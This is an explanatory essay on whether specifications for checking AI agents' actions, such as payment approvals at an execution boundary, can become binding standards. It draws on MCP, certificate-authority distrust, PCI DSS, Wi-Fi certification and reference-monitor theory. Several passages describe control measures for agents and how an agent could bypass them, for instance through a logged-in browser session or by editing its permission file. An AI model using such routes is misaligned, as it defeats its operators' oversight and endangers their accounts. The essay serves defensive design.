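# Can a technical specification become an industry standard for AI agents?

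## Specifications, standards and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out through tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a company's bank account. A wrong choice can do more harm than a wrong answer in a chat window because it changes something outside the conversation. Several groups have therefore written down what must happen before an agent's proposed action takes effect. For example, *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions under which software may let a proposed bank transfer go ahead. Some of these groups want competing vendors to build the same rules into their products, each with its own code. Their success depends partly on software and partly on what makes companies follow a document they did not write.

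### Specifications and standards

A specification is a document that sets out what an implementation (the software or hardware that someone builds from it) must do. Anyone can write and publish one, and it is still a specification even if nobody follows it.

According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1976), a technical specification lays down characteristics of a product or service, such as performance, safety or dimensions. It becomes a formal standard when the affected interests broadly agree on it and a recognised body approves it. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, keeps both conditions. A glossary from EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, repeats the definition almost word for word and adds that compliance "is not compulsory".

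A specification becomes a de facto standard when so many parties build on it that a company which departs from it loses customers or partners, whether or not a committee ever voted on it. The obvious candidate among agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a message format through which agents reach tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* called it an "open standard" when the specification was new. By July 2026, Anthropic was calling it "the industry standard" in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which reported more than 400 million downloads a month of the ready-made code for using it. That claim comes from MCP's originator, and the download figure doesn't show how many vendors would lose anything by leaving.

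For AI agents, a specification is a standard in the useful sense when many independent parties follow it because they would lose something by departing from it. A specification can meet this test without a committee's approval, and approval alone is not enough.

### Conformance and interoperability

Conformance is agreement between one implementation and the specification. For instance, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project scores the code libraries that developers use to build on MCP, and reported a 100% conformance pass rate for its official Ruby library. Interoperability is the ability of separately built implementations to work together and to give the same meaning to what they exchange. Conformance often does not bring interoperability.

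Two products in a hospital can both conform to DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, and still not work together. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.2 2026b* (2026) allows a conforming product to leave out optional components, so a simple film digitizer need not support the kinds of image that other machines produce. A CT scanner and an image archive can therefore both conform while supporting different subsets of DICOM. Innolitics' *What is a DICOM Conformance Statement?* warns buyers that the two will not work together unless their subsets complement each other.

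Internet telephony provides the reverse case. When a caller presses 2 for billing, the phone sends a tone, and an internet engineering document called RFC 4733 gives such tones their own media stream. No Jitter, a trade publication on business telephony, found products that put the tones into a different kind of message instead. Two such products can exchange tones even though neither follows RFC 4733, but problems start when someone connects a third product that does follow it. An article in the telecoms magazine Pipeline raises the same concern about non-conforming products in general.

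Careless engineering only partly explains why products that comply with a standard can still be incompatible. *Standard-compliant, but incompatible?!* (2007), a journal article based on three case studies and a debate among experts, attributed many of the fixable causes to how committees develop standards. It concluded that some of the dilemmas have no easy solution.

For agents, conformance needs closer attention than interoperability, because most rules about an agent's authority concern what it must refuse to do. *Interoperability Testing*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, explains that interoperability tests can specify only functional behaviour and cannot deliberately cause protocol errors. Two payment systems could therefore exchange valid approvals for a year without anyone learning how either handles a forged one.

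### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Writers of specifications use a few capitalised words to tell builders how much freedom they have. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defined these words for internet protocols, and the MCP documents use the same words. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that a builder may have valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY marks an optional item, but a product without the option must be prepared to work with a product that includes it, and vice versa, though perhaps with reduced functionality.

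Bradner wanted writers to use the imperatives sparingly, only where products need them to work together or where behaviour could cause harm, and never to impose a method that interoperability doesn't require. But products built to a specification with too few imperatives can fail to work together. No Jitter counted words in RFC 3261, the core document of the telephony protocol SIP, and found "may" 381 times and "should" 344 times, against 631 for "must" and 4 for "shall". A word count is a rough measure, but 725 optional or advisory words against 635 mandatory ones leave builders a lot to decide for themselves. No Jitter concluded that two systems can comply fully with the document and still be completely incompatible.

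A usable rule needs both a strong word and content that two strangers would check in the same way. The Model Context Protocol page on tools states that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who is able to deny a tool call. Because the word is SHOULD, a vendor that has weighed the matter and decided to let payments through without human review can still claim to conform. The same page lists "Implement proper access controls" as a MUST for servers that offer tools. That requirement is absolute, but nobody can test it without first deciding what "proper" means.

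### One payment, from request to effect

Four parts of an agent matter for questions of authority: the model, the software around it, the tools and the credentials. The model takes in text and produces text, including structured proposals to use tools. It cannot move money without the other three parts. The software around it is ordinary code that gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools, extracts any proposals from its output and sends them on. The tools are the programs that do the work, such as a payment service. The credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a bank or database requires before it accepts an instruction.

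For example, the owner of a small firm might give an accounting agent a single permission, to pay Alice for one 400-euro invoice, once, before Friday. The owner types a request to pay Alice's invoice. The model turns the request into a plan to find the invoice in the mailbox, read the amount and account number, and pay. The surrounding software has already fetched a list of tools from the payment server. The model picks the payment tool and fills in a recipient, an amount and a currency.

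The software then puts the proposal into a message. In the format specified by Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the message is a few lines long and includes the method "tools/call", the name of the tool, and the arguments with their values. The payment server receives the message, attaches the firm's bank credential and submits the order, and the money leaves the account. The server returns a result to the software, which passes it to the model. The model then generates a message telling the owner that the payment went through.

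The action can change at any of these steps. Someone may have planted a different account number in the invoice. The model may read "400,00" as forty thousand. The connection may drop after the bank has made the payment, so the software tries again and Alice receives 800 euros. The order may also wait in a queue until Saturday. Wu and colleagues write that the final action may differ materially from the request or plan behind it, and that an approval may cover an earlier version of the action than the one executed. In their view, an agent gains no authority merely by producing a well-formed proposal.

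### The authority boundary

The authority boundary is the last point at which someone or something can still refuse a proposed action before it affects anything outside the agent. In the invoice example, this point is in the payment server, just before the server uses the bank credential. Until then, the payment is only text on the firm's side and the firm can stop it without consequence, but after that it has to ask the bank to return the money.

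Wu and colleagues call nearly the same place the execution boundary, and their specification, EBL-Core, gives an example of a rule there. The check receives one complete action with every relevant value filled in, so it does not accept a plan or a payment with no recipient specified. If policy and evidence allow the action, the system can issue a grant for exactly that action. The grant ends after its first successful use, or earlier if it expires or an administrator revokes it. Changing the account number after approval creates a new action, which the old grant does not cover. In these terms, the owner's permission would be one grant, for Alice's account and 400 euros, that ends with the first payment or at the start of Friday.

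A behavioural invariant is a condition that must hold in every run of a system. Two examples are "no payment without a valid approval" and "no second payment under the same approval". This is a strict requirement, since an agent that handles 999 invoices out of 1,000 correctly has still broken the invariant.

The check at the boundary compares a payment's recipient, amount and time, and the record of earlier payments, with the permission. This works for any vendor's model, for next year's replacement, and for a model that an attacker has fooled. If a vendor instead promised that its model never intends to defraud anyone, testers would have nothing common to examine, because intentions have no agreed measure and vendors' models differ internally. A promise that the model never announces a payment it should not make would be easier to test, but a model's statements may not match its actions.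 It can write that it is paying Alice 400 euros and, in the same output, fill in somebody else's account number.

The vendor accepts a check with limited scope. The check cannot establish that Alice did the work or that the owner's permission reflects what the owner wanted, and Wu and colleagues expressly do not claim that the evidence is true or the human intent correct. It does not prevent harm from words alone, such as bad tax advice that the owner follows. It protects the account only if the agent has no other way to reach it. An agent that also controls a browser logged in to the bank could move money without passing the check, and EBL-Core leaves it to whoever deploys the system to close that route.

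Two vendors could both put a check in the right place and still disagree about what it means. For example, 11:30 on Thursday night in Lisbon is already Friday in Berlin, and an attempt that timed out may or may not count when an approval allows an action once. Unless a specification settles such points, an approval from one product will mean something else in another. Nobody yet knows whether independently developed implementations of EBL-Core would interoperate, because Wu and colleagues tried a limited profile for transfers and left that question to future studies.

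### Two message formats, and what they leave open

MCP is a format that an agent's software uses to request a list of a server's tools and then call one of them with named arguments. In the invoice example, the software would use MCP to send the payment call to the payment server.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is a format for one agent to hand a task to another and track it until it is completed, fails, or is cancelled or rejected. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the delegating agent does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

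The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using the two formats together, with MCP for tools and A2A for agents. But if the owner's agent hands Alice's invoice to a bookkeeping agent from another vendor, the authority boundary is inside a system that the owner's agent cannot inspect. The owner can receive an A2A message reporting the task as completed and still not know which check, if any, came before the payment.

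A specification of boundary rules would fill that gap if vendors followed it. Whether they would depends on three things. The first is who would make them comply. The United States government has begun to take an interest, but the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards.

A standard can exist without prescribing a test of whether vendors comply. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.2 2026c* (2026), for example, expressly leaves out procedures for testing conformance. This is less of a problem for hospitals than for people with bank accounts, because hospital staff can see when a scan will not open, while a missing payment check goes unnoticed until money has gone to the wrong place.

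The last question is how the computer protections that nearly everyone already relies on came to be adopted. These include memory protection, which stops one program from overwriting another, and type systems, which reject certain faulty programs before they run. Competing vendors may have adopted them because somebody wrote a specification and held them to it, or the protections may have spread in some other way.

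## What makes a standard binding on competing vendors

A standard is binding when a vendor that departs from it is likely to be noticed and to lose by it. Customers, companies that control access to users, business partners with contracts, and courts can all impose that loss. These forces don't all suit the same kind of rule, and the one that spreads message formats does very little to enforce a payment check.

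### Network effects

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes a fire that destroyed much of historic Baltimore early in the twentieth century. Fire companies came to help from as far away as New York, but most could only stand by because their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. Each place had couplings that worked with its own equipment, and until then the differences had caused little harm.

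A format has a network effect when each user benefits from others using it. In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal distinguish the coordination problem that network effects create from the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each party does better by leaving the burden to others.

Suppose vendors A and B each choose between message formats X and Y. A has already built on X and B on Y. If both use the same format, the vendor that had already built on it earns 10 million euros a year and the other earns 7 million. If they choose different formats, customers cannot combine their products and each vendor earns 4 million. In each cell below, A's earnings come first.

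| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 10, 7 | 4, 4 |
| **A uses Y** | 4, 4 | 7, 10 |

Once both use X, B stays even though it would have preferred Y, because leaving would cut its payoff from 7 to 4. Nobody has to check B's compliance, since its connections would fail as soon as it left. The same reasoning holds if both start on Y, so the game shows that the winning format is hard to leave, but not which format will win. If MCP binds anyone, it does so by making vendors worse off if they leave.

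Now suppose that vendors A and B each earn 10 and are deciding whether to check every payment against the owner's permission. The check costs a vendor 3 a year and prevents harm worth 10. The vendor itself would have borne 2 of that harm, and its rival another 2, since a publicised theft makes customers wary of all agents. Outsiders, such as banks and the people who lost money, would have borne the other 6. If only one vendor builds the check, it earns 10 − 3 + 2 = 9 and its rival earns 10 + 2 = 12. If both build it, each earns 10 − 3 + 2 + 2 = 11.

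| | B builds the check | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds the check** | 11, 11 | 9, 12 |
| **A skips it** | 12, 9 | 10, 10 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by skipping the check. B faces the same choice, so both skip it and earn 10 each, although each would have earned 11 if both ran it. The table leaves out the outsiders, who lose 6 for each missing check. Publishing a specification changes none of these numbers, so both vendors could sign it and still skip the check.

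The outcome changes if skipping the check becomes expensive. Suppose a vendor that skips it is caught with probability *p* and then loses *L*. The vendor will build the check if *p* × *L* exceeds the 1 it saves by skipping. If one offender in ten is caught, the loss has to exceed 10, which is a year's earnings. If nine in ten are caught, a loss of 1.2 is enough. Customers could also change the outcome by paying more for products with the check, provided they can tell which ones have it.

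A bank could not make the safety rule as binding as a format by refusing every order that arrives without a signed grant. A vendor that issued no grants could then make no payments. But the bank would see only the signature, so a vendor could sign every order automatically, without comparing it with the owner's permission, and its payments would still go through.

### Gatekeepers

Website security works like the payment check. A browser treats a connection to a bank's website as secure only if the site presents a certificate, a signed file linking a cryptographic key to the bank's domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. A careless authority might issue one for the bank's domain to a criminal, which would harm the bank's customers even though they had never dealt with the authority.

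The CA/Browser Forum publishes the industry's rules for certificate authorities, called the Baseline Requirements. Browser makers enforce them through lists of the authorities their browsers trust. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), a certificate can bring up a warning or an error page if its authority is trusted neither by Chrome nor in the user's own settings. Few shops or banks would pay for a certificate that triggers warnings for their visitors.

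On 14 September 2015, for example, the Thawte brand of Symantec, which then owned several large certificate authorities, issued a pre-certificate (the version of a certificate that goes into public records) for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google discovered it through Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of certificates. Since January of that year, Chrome had required authorities to log all "extended validation" certificates, and this one was in two logs, one of them run by another company. Domain owners can search such logs for certificates they never ordered.

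Symantec said the certificates were only for testing, according to SecurityWeek. Five days after the incident, Markham (2015) told a Mozilla mailing list in *Pre-cert misissuance* that Symantec had dismissed people over it. Some of the other improper certificates were for opera.com, and Opera blocked them in its own browser, according to its *Misissued certificates*.

In January 2017, somebody posted another set of questionable Symantec certificates to a public Mozilla newsgroup. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), many of them broke the Baseline Requirements. More seriously, the investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without the necessary oversight, and had known for some time about security deficiencies at those organisations.

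After a long public debate, Google withdrew Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates in stages. The version planned for April 2018 would reject those issued before June 2016, and the one planned for October 2018 would reject nearly everything from Symantec's old infrastructure. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision as a consensus across browsers. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned site owners that their sites would break in major browsers unless they replaced their certificates. The browser makers made Symantec's product useless to its customers without fining the company or taking it to court, and those customers could buy the same thing elsewhere. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of building a new infrastructure.

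Google did much the same to Entrust, another certificate authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome would show a full-page warning for certificates Entrust issued after 11 November 2024, while older ones would keep working until they expired. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would block new certificates from two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, starting on 1 August that year.

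Certificate authorities that have done nothing wrong also adjust to Chrome's rules in advance. From September 2027, Google will accept at most two active roots from each authority (a root is the top-level certificate from which an authority's other certificates derive their trust). DigiCert has told its customers that it will move new certificates to its newer roots in November 2026, ten months before the limit takes effect. Such early compliance is better evidence of binding force than the punishments are, because it shows vendors changing what they do before anyone punishes them.

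Still, the mechanism is slow. Three years passed between the google.com certificate and the last stage of Symantec's removal, partly because blocking a large authority may stop thousands of ordinary sites from working for the browser maker's own users. Google was also both accuser and judge in the Entrust case, and an authority that disagrees with its judgment has little recourse if it wants to reach Chrome's users. Public logs also expose only some breaches, because they show that a certificate exists but not how carefully the authority checked the applicant. It took an investigation to uncover Symantec's arrangements with outside organisations.

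### Contract

Card networks have bound merchants to a security standard mainly through contracts. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets requirements for anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data. A separate body, the PCI Security Standards Council, writes the standard. Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that Mastercard enforces it on its own network through the acquirer, the bank that handles card payments for a merchant. The acquirer has to pass on the requirements, collect evidence of compliance and report to Mastercard twice a year on its larger merchants.

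The evidence of compliance a merchant must provide depends on its size. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires merchants with more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year to have an annual assessment by an approved assessor, who may be a specially certified employee. Merchants with between one and six million complete a self-assessment questionnaire, in some cases with an assessor's help. The smallest merchants must also comply with the whole standard, but they don't have to prove it to Mastercard.

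A large merchant that fails to comply may be fined up to 25,000 dollars for the first violation in a calendar year, rising to 200,000 for the fourth. These sums are small for companies of this size. Over six million transactions, the first fine is less than half a cent per transaction, and all four together are about six cents. The larger risk is that the merchant can also be terminated, and a retailer that can no longer take Mastercard loses sales every day. Without that risk, a large retailer might sensibly pay the fines and put off an expensive security programme.

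Mastercard gives the banks their own reason to press the merchants. If thieves steal card data, a bank that has followed the programme may qualify for reduced costs. In terms of the payment-check game, the contract moves some of the outsiders' loss back to companies that could have prevented it.

Enforcement is weakest at detecting violations. A questionnaire relies on the honesty and competence of the merchant that fills it in. The first outsider to learn that a small shop ignored the standard may well be the forensic investigator who arrives after a theft. Mastercard's schedule lists no fines for the smallest merchants, although a confirmed theft can move one of them into the strictest category, where the highest fines apply. The banks don't have to submit proof of their own compliance, though Mastercard can audit them. A contract can therefore require everyone in a chain to follow a standard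 but require only some of them to prove that they do.

### A trademark that buyers ask for

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes the 802.11 standards that Wi-Fi products use. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an association of companies, tests the products and owns the trademark "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED". According to Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Overview* (2020), a manufacturer sends two samples to an authorised laboratory, where the product must work with all the equipment in a fixed test bed. Half of all products need a second round of testing.

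Only a Wi-Fi Alliance member whose product has passed the certification tests may use the certification mark or describe the product as "Wi-Fi compliant". However, the Alliance's *Brand Style Guide* (2023) allows anybody to print the plain word "Wi-Fi" on an uncertified product. A manufacturer can therefore sell a Wi-Fi router without taking the tests.

A vendor that skips Wi-Fi certification may lose customers. Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification* states that service providers and corporate IT managers specify certified products. The Alliance owns the certification mark and is describing its own market, but EdTech Magazine's *Look for Wi-Fi Alliance Certification to Ensure Upgraded Security* (2023) adds that the Alliance certifies all Wi-Fi hardware from major vendors. If large companies keep paying for tests they could legally avoid, the mark is presumably worth something to them.

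The Alliance then used the mark to spread WPA3, a set of protections for wireless networks that includes better protection against password guessing. According to DEKRA, a testing company, WPA3 was optional for certified products at first and mandatory from 1 July 2020. EdTech Magazine notes that the IEEE standard behind Wi-Fi 6 does not fully require WPA3, but a manufacturer that wanted the mark for compatibility now had to include WPA3 too.

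This kind of bundling can solve the problem in the payment-check game. Suppose a certification mark is worth 4 a year to a vendor, and the vendor can get it only with the check. Skipping the check still saves 1, but it now loses the vendor the mark's 4. For a group that wants a safety rule for agents, this is a more promising model than a message format alone. But it depends on two things the Alliance already had in 2020: buyers wanted the mark before the security rule was added, and a laboratory could test a sample for WPA3.

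### Law, purchasing and liability

According to Büthe and Mattli, a standard becomes legally binding only when it forms the technical basis of a law or regulation. A legislature can do this by citing the standard. Many American states, for example, have written the National Electrical Code, which a private association produces, into their building rules. An electrician in those states who departs from the code breaks the law.

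The European Union usually takes a less direct route. An EU law on a type of product sets "essential requirements" in general terms, for instance that small children must not be able to choke on parts of a toy. The European Commission asks a European standards body to work out the technical details, such as the size of a cylinder into which a loose part must not fit. If the Commission accepts the resulting standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it full legal effect as a harmonised standard. A toy that conforms to the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

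The manufacturer can still ignore the standard and meet the law in some other way. But it then has to demonstrate that its own solution is good enough, and a toy maker has to pay an outside body to examine the design. Most manufacturers have an obvious reason to follow the standard, because inspectors can order an unsafe product off the market and following the standard is the cheapest way to avoid that penalty.

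A standard can also enter many countries' laws at once. Büthe and Mattli note that members of the World Trade Organization must, whenever possible, base product rules that affect market access on international standards. Groups with a specification therefore have a reason to take it to ISO or the International Electrotechnical Commission.

A large buyer, such as a government agency, can require vendors to meet a standard as a condition of purchase, without new legislation. This directly affects only companies that want to sell to that buyer, but other customers may also get the compliant product if a vendor finds it cheaper to build one version for everyone. The requirement does little for safety if the buyer accepts a vendor's claim of compliance without checking it.

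Liability takes effect after harm has occurred, when an injured customer can sue and a court may treat a departure from a recognised standard as evidence of carelessness. Following the standard helps the defendant but does not guarantee a win. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tug companies supplied them at the time. An agent vendor could likewise lose a case over a missing payment check before any standard required one. But the victim would first have to find out that the check was missing, and small losses rarely justify a lawsuit.

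Insurance can apply some of that pressure earlier. An insurer that would have to pay for a wrongful transfer has a reason to ask about payment checks before it sells the policy, and to charge more or refuse cover if the answers are poor. However, customers may overstate what they do, which is also a risk for a card network that relies on questionnaires.

### Three conditions

Where a standard has real force, someone outside the vendor can detect a breach, and someone has both the power and the desire to impose a loss for it. A vendor deciding whether to skip the payment check compares what it would save with the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the chance that the party with power acts times the loss. If skipping the check saves 1 unit and both chances are one half, the loss has to exceed 4 units to deter the vendor. If either chance is zero, no loss is large enough.

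A shared message format meets all of these conditions without anyone deciding anything, because a vendor that departs from it can't connect, which both exposes the departure and penalizes it. With safety rules, people have to detect and punish departures, and they may lack the knowledge, the power or the motive. Mastercard has plenty of power over a small shop but may know little about it. A domain owner who finds a false certificate in a log knows what happened but can't remove the authority that issued it from anyone's browser, and needs Google or Mozilla to care enough to do so. They probably do care, because a user who loses money on a fake banking site may blame the browser.

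A safety standard can have force because its backers want to keep competitors out. Büthe and Mattli describe how a Japanese product-safety association adopted a standard for skis in 1986 at the request of Japan's young ski industry. No foreign manufacturer met the design specifications, so none could get the safety seal. The stated reason was that Japanese snow was "different". Agent vendors may have similar reasons to support a standard that their own products already meet.

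### A standard that websites only claimed to follow

Most of the cases above are successes, so they are an easy test of the three conditions. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) is a harder test. The World Wide Web Consortium, the main standards body for the web, approved this privacy standard in 2002. It let a website describe its use of personal data in short codes that a browser could read.

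Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, blocked certain cookies (small files that let a company recognise a returning visitor) if the site behind them sent no P3P codes or sent codes that described unacceptable practices. Advertising companies needed those cookies, so on the face of it Microsoft had the same hold over websites that Google later had over Entrust.

Many websites sent whatever codes got their cookies through. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) collected the codes of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Thousands of sites used the same set of invalid codes, which others had recommended for getting around the blocking. For a time, Google sent text that began "This is not a P3P policy!", and Internet Explorer still accepted the cookies because it ignored codes it did not recognise.

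The browser could detect whether a site made an acceptable claim, but not what the site did with the data afterwards. It therefore penalized sites that made no claim or truthfully described practices the browser rejected, and a site could easily avoid the penalty by making a false claim. Microsoft could have rejected malformed codes, but it had limited motive to do so because familiar sites would then have stopped working properly for its own users.

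So P3P fits the three conditions, provided that detection means detecting a breach of the rule itself. A signed grant from an agent vendor could be the same kind of claim as a P3P code. A bank that accepts the grant learns that the vendor's software produced a signature, but would need further evidence that the software had checked the payment against the owner's permission.

The conditions could be wrong. The clearest evidence against them would be a costly safety standard that most competing vendors followed for years even though no outsider could detect violations. Engineers sometimes follow a good specification out of professional pride, and a vendor may adopt a cheap rule because it prevents embarrassing failures, but this compliance may not last once a competitor starts saving money by violating the standard.

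### Can a voluntary standard bind?

A voluntary standard isn't binding in law, because companies may ignore it, and Büthe and Mattli draw the line in the same place. But such a standard can still constrain what companies do in practice. Symantec gave up its certificate business because browser makers stopped trusting it, without any court order. Few retailers leave Mastercard's network, though they are free to do so at any time.

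A specification has no force until somebody with power adopts it, and in these cases the browser makers and Mastercard were the ones with power. But the document still affects how they use that power. Without the Baseline Requirements, Google could have removed Symantec only on its own say-so, and other browser makers would have had no agreed rule for judging the same certificates. With a written rule, vendors also know in advance what will get them into trouble. A group that has published a specification for agents therefore has to find a gatekeeper, large buyer, insurer or legislature that will use it.

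A more serious worry is that a voluntary standard could bind every vendor in the market and require almost nothing of them. Büthe and Mattli observe that the participants in standards bodies tend to be mainly the firms that make the product and the firms that buy it as an input, while non-commercial interests are under-represented. In the payment-check game, most of the benefit goes to people who don't help write the standard. Vendors who write their own rule have a strong incentive to choose one they already meet, or one so vague that nobody can show a breach.

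## Which rules can be written for the authority boundary

A rule can bind vendors only if outsiders can tell when someone breaks it. They can easily check a rule like "no second payment under the same approval", but "check payments properly" is too vague to test. Computer scientists worked out much of this distinction long before AI agents existed, because operating systems also had to restrict untrusted programs.

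### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. James Anderson's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), proposed a reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses each attempt by a program to access data or a device. The report set three requirements for the monitor. The system must always invoke it, so that no program can bypass it. Programs must not be able to tamper with it. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

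In the invoice example, the check in the payment server is the monitor, and the model and the software around it are the untrusted program. An agent that also has a browser logged in to the bank violates the first demand. An agent that can edit the file containing the owner's permission violates the second. The third is a good reason to keep language models out of the check, since nobody can work out what a model would do with every possible payment.

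It is hard to build a check that an agent cannot bypass and that also has enough information to identify what the agent is doing. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that examines an agent's actions before tools carry them out, and compares four places to put it. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, is the hardest to bypass, but it has access only to low-level operations such as opening a connection, so it can't distinguish a payment from a newsletter. Code inside the agent's own program has access to the user's request and the whole conversation, but a bug or a malicious component may call a tool without going through it. A gateway between the agent and its tools receives each call with its arguments, but misses anything that takes another route. The fourth place is inside the service of a vendor that hosts the agent, but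 the customer then has to trust the vendor to call the check every time.

Errico does not accept a kernel monitor alone as conforming to AARM, because much of the specification depends on context that the kernel cannot access.

### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops it before a forbidden step. The monitor knows only what has happened so far in this run. It can therefore act only on rules whose violation shows at a definite point in a single run, which theorists call safety properties. In symbols, let *P* be the set of runs that obey the rule. If a run σ breaks the rule, there is some step *n* such that

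no run that begins with σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ belongs to *P*.

"No second payment under the same approval" is a safety property, because once a second payment is made, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Alice eventually gets her money" is not a safety property, because the payment may still arrive however long she has waited. "Alice gets her money before Friday" can be violated at a definite point, but a monitor that can only refuse actions can't enforce it, because it can't make a payment happen or stop the deadline from passing. A monitor that can also change or delay steps can enforce somewhat more.

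Many company rules are awkward because they permit an action and impose a duty that falls due after it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compliance officer who may read a regulated dataset but must log the access within 60 seconds. The paper's prototype, AgenticRei, notifies the agent of such a duty along with the result of the action, sets a deadline and raises an alarm if the deadline passes, but by then the breach has happened. To prevent the breach, a specification has to require the log entry before the officer sees any data.

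A system that does nothing never violates a safety property. An agent that refuses to pay anybody would satisfy every safety property in a specification, so the specification also has to define which actions the check must allow.

### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose the owner's mailbox also contains a letter about an employee's salary, and the owner wants nothing in that letter to reach Alice. The agent pays her with the reference "INV-17, thanks". Nobody can tell from this run alone whether the agent kept the rule. If it would have written "INV-17, thank you" had the salary been higher, someone who knew the pattern could learn something about the salary. Checking the rule requires comparing runs that differ only in the letter.

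Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2010) set out a general theory of rules about sets of runs. A well-known example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. For every pair of runs *s* and *t*:

public inputs of *s* = public inputs of *t* ⇒ public outputs of *s* = public outputs of *t*

(The arrow ⇒ means "implies".) A monitor that watches one run can't enforce this rule exactly, because it has no access to the other run. Language models make enforcement harder still, because the same input may produce different outputs by chance, so one would have to compare the probabilities of the outputs.

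Engineers usually settle for a cruder rule that applies to one run at a time. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a format for agent policies with software that evaluates them, uses labels. The host, the program that runs the agent, tracks where data came from and supplies a label such as "confidential". Each tool has a clearance, and the policy compares it with the label. The policy could block any free text to Alice once the agent has read the salary letter.

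A monitor can enforce that if the labels are right, but it will stop many harmless messages. Errico considers tracking data through a model an open problem, because the model may summarise or paraphrase what it read. Controls on who can open a file don't solve this problem. Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) point out in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* that proving noninterference also requires tracking how information spreads after access.

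The six candidate invariants below avoid this difficulty, because each concerns a single run.

### Every path passes through the check

Complete mediation means that no action takes effect unless the check has allowed it. If *a* is an action with every value filled in, then

*a* takes effect at time *t* ⇒ the check allowed *a* at some earlier time *s*.

AARM's *Conformance Requirements* state, "No action may bypass the control plane." To comply, the small firm has to remove the browser session logged in to the bank.

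*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) applies the rule to the executor, the program that performs the action. The executor acts only if it receives a signed authorisation from the check. The authorisation contains a hash of the action, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. An agent that finds another way to call the payment server still cannot make a payment, because it has no authorisation.

Fatmi tested direct calls, a different client library, reused authorisations, duplicate requests and outdated policies, and reports that none got through. Fatmi also measured coverage, defined as 1 minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid authorisation, and found it was 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means seven attempts in 10,000 executed without a valid authorisation. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test program, but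 if those attempts never executed, coverage should have been exactly 1. The executor was also part of a test program on one computer, so the results support the design but don't show that a real bank account can't be accessed another way.

The other invariants are of little use without this one. Lo and colleagues prove that the checks in their formal model hold regardless of what the language model outputs, but the proof assumes complete mediation and correct checks.

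### Delegated rights

When agent A passes a task to agent B, it should not hand over rights that it lacks:

rights that A delegates to B ⊆ rights of A

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The owner's agent may pay Alice 400 euros once. It can pass that right, or a smaller one, to a bookkeeping agent, but it can't give the bookkeeping agent a right to pay Bob.

The subset rule is not quite enough for rights that run out. The owner's agent could delegate the same payment to two bookkeepers. Neither would have more than the original right, but if both paid, Alice would receive 800 euros. For such rights, the total that A uses and delegates must not exceed what A received.

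B may also already have rights that A lacks. In Touba, the programming language that Lo and colleagues study, a specialist agent keeps its own declared capabilities when another agent calls it. Those capabilities are often the reason for calling a specialist, just as a client may hire a tax adviser to file documents that the client cannot. But an agent with few rights could get the specialist to misuse its greater ones, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. The rule therefore has to cover the rights that B uses on A's behalf, and the check has to identify whom B is acting for.

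AARM supplies some of this information by requiring each action to carry the identity of the human, service account, agent and session. None of its six core requirements includes the subset rule, and Errico considers attacks that spread from agent to agent only partly solved.

### One approval for one action

An approval *g* should cover one exact action and work once:

*a* takes effect under *g* ⇒ *a* is the action named in *g*, and *g* has no other use

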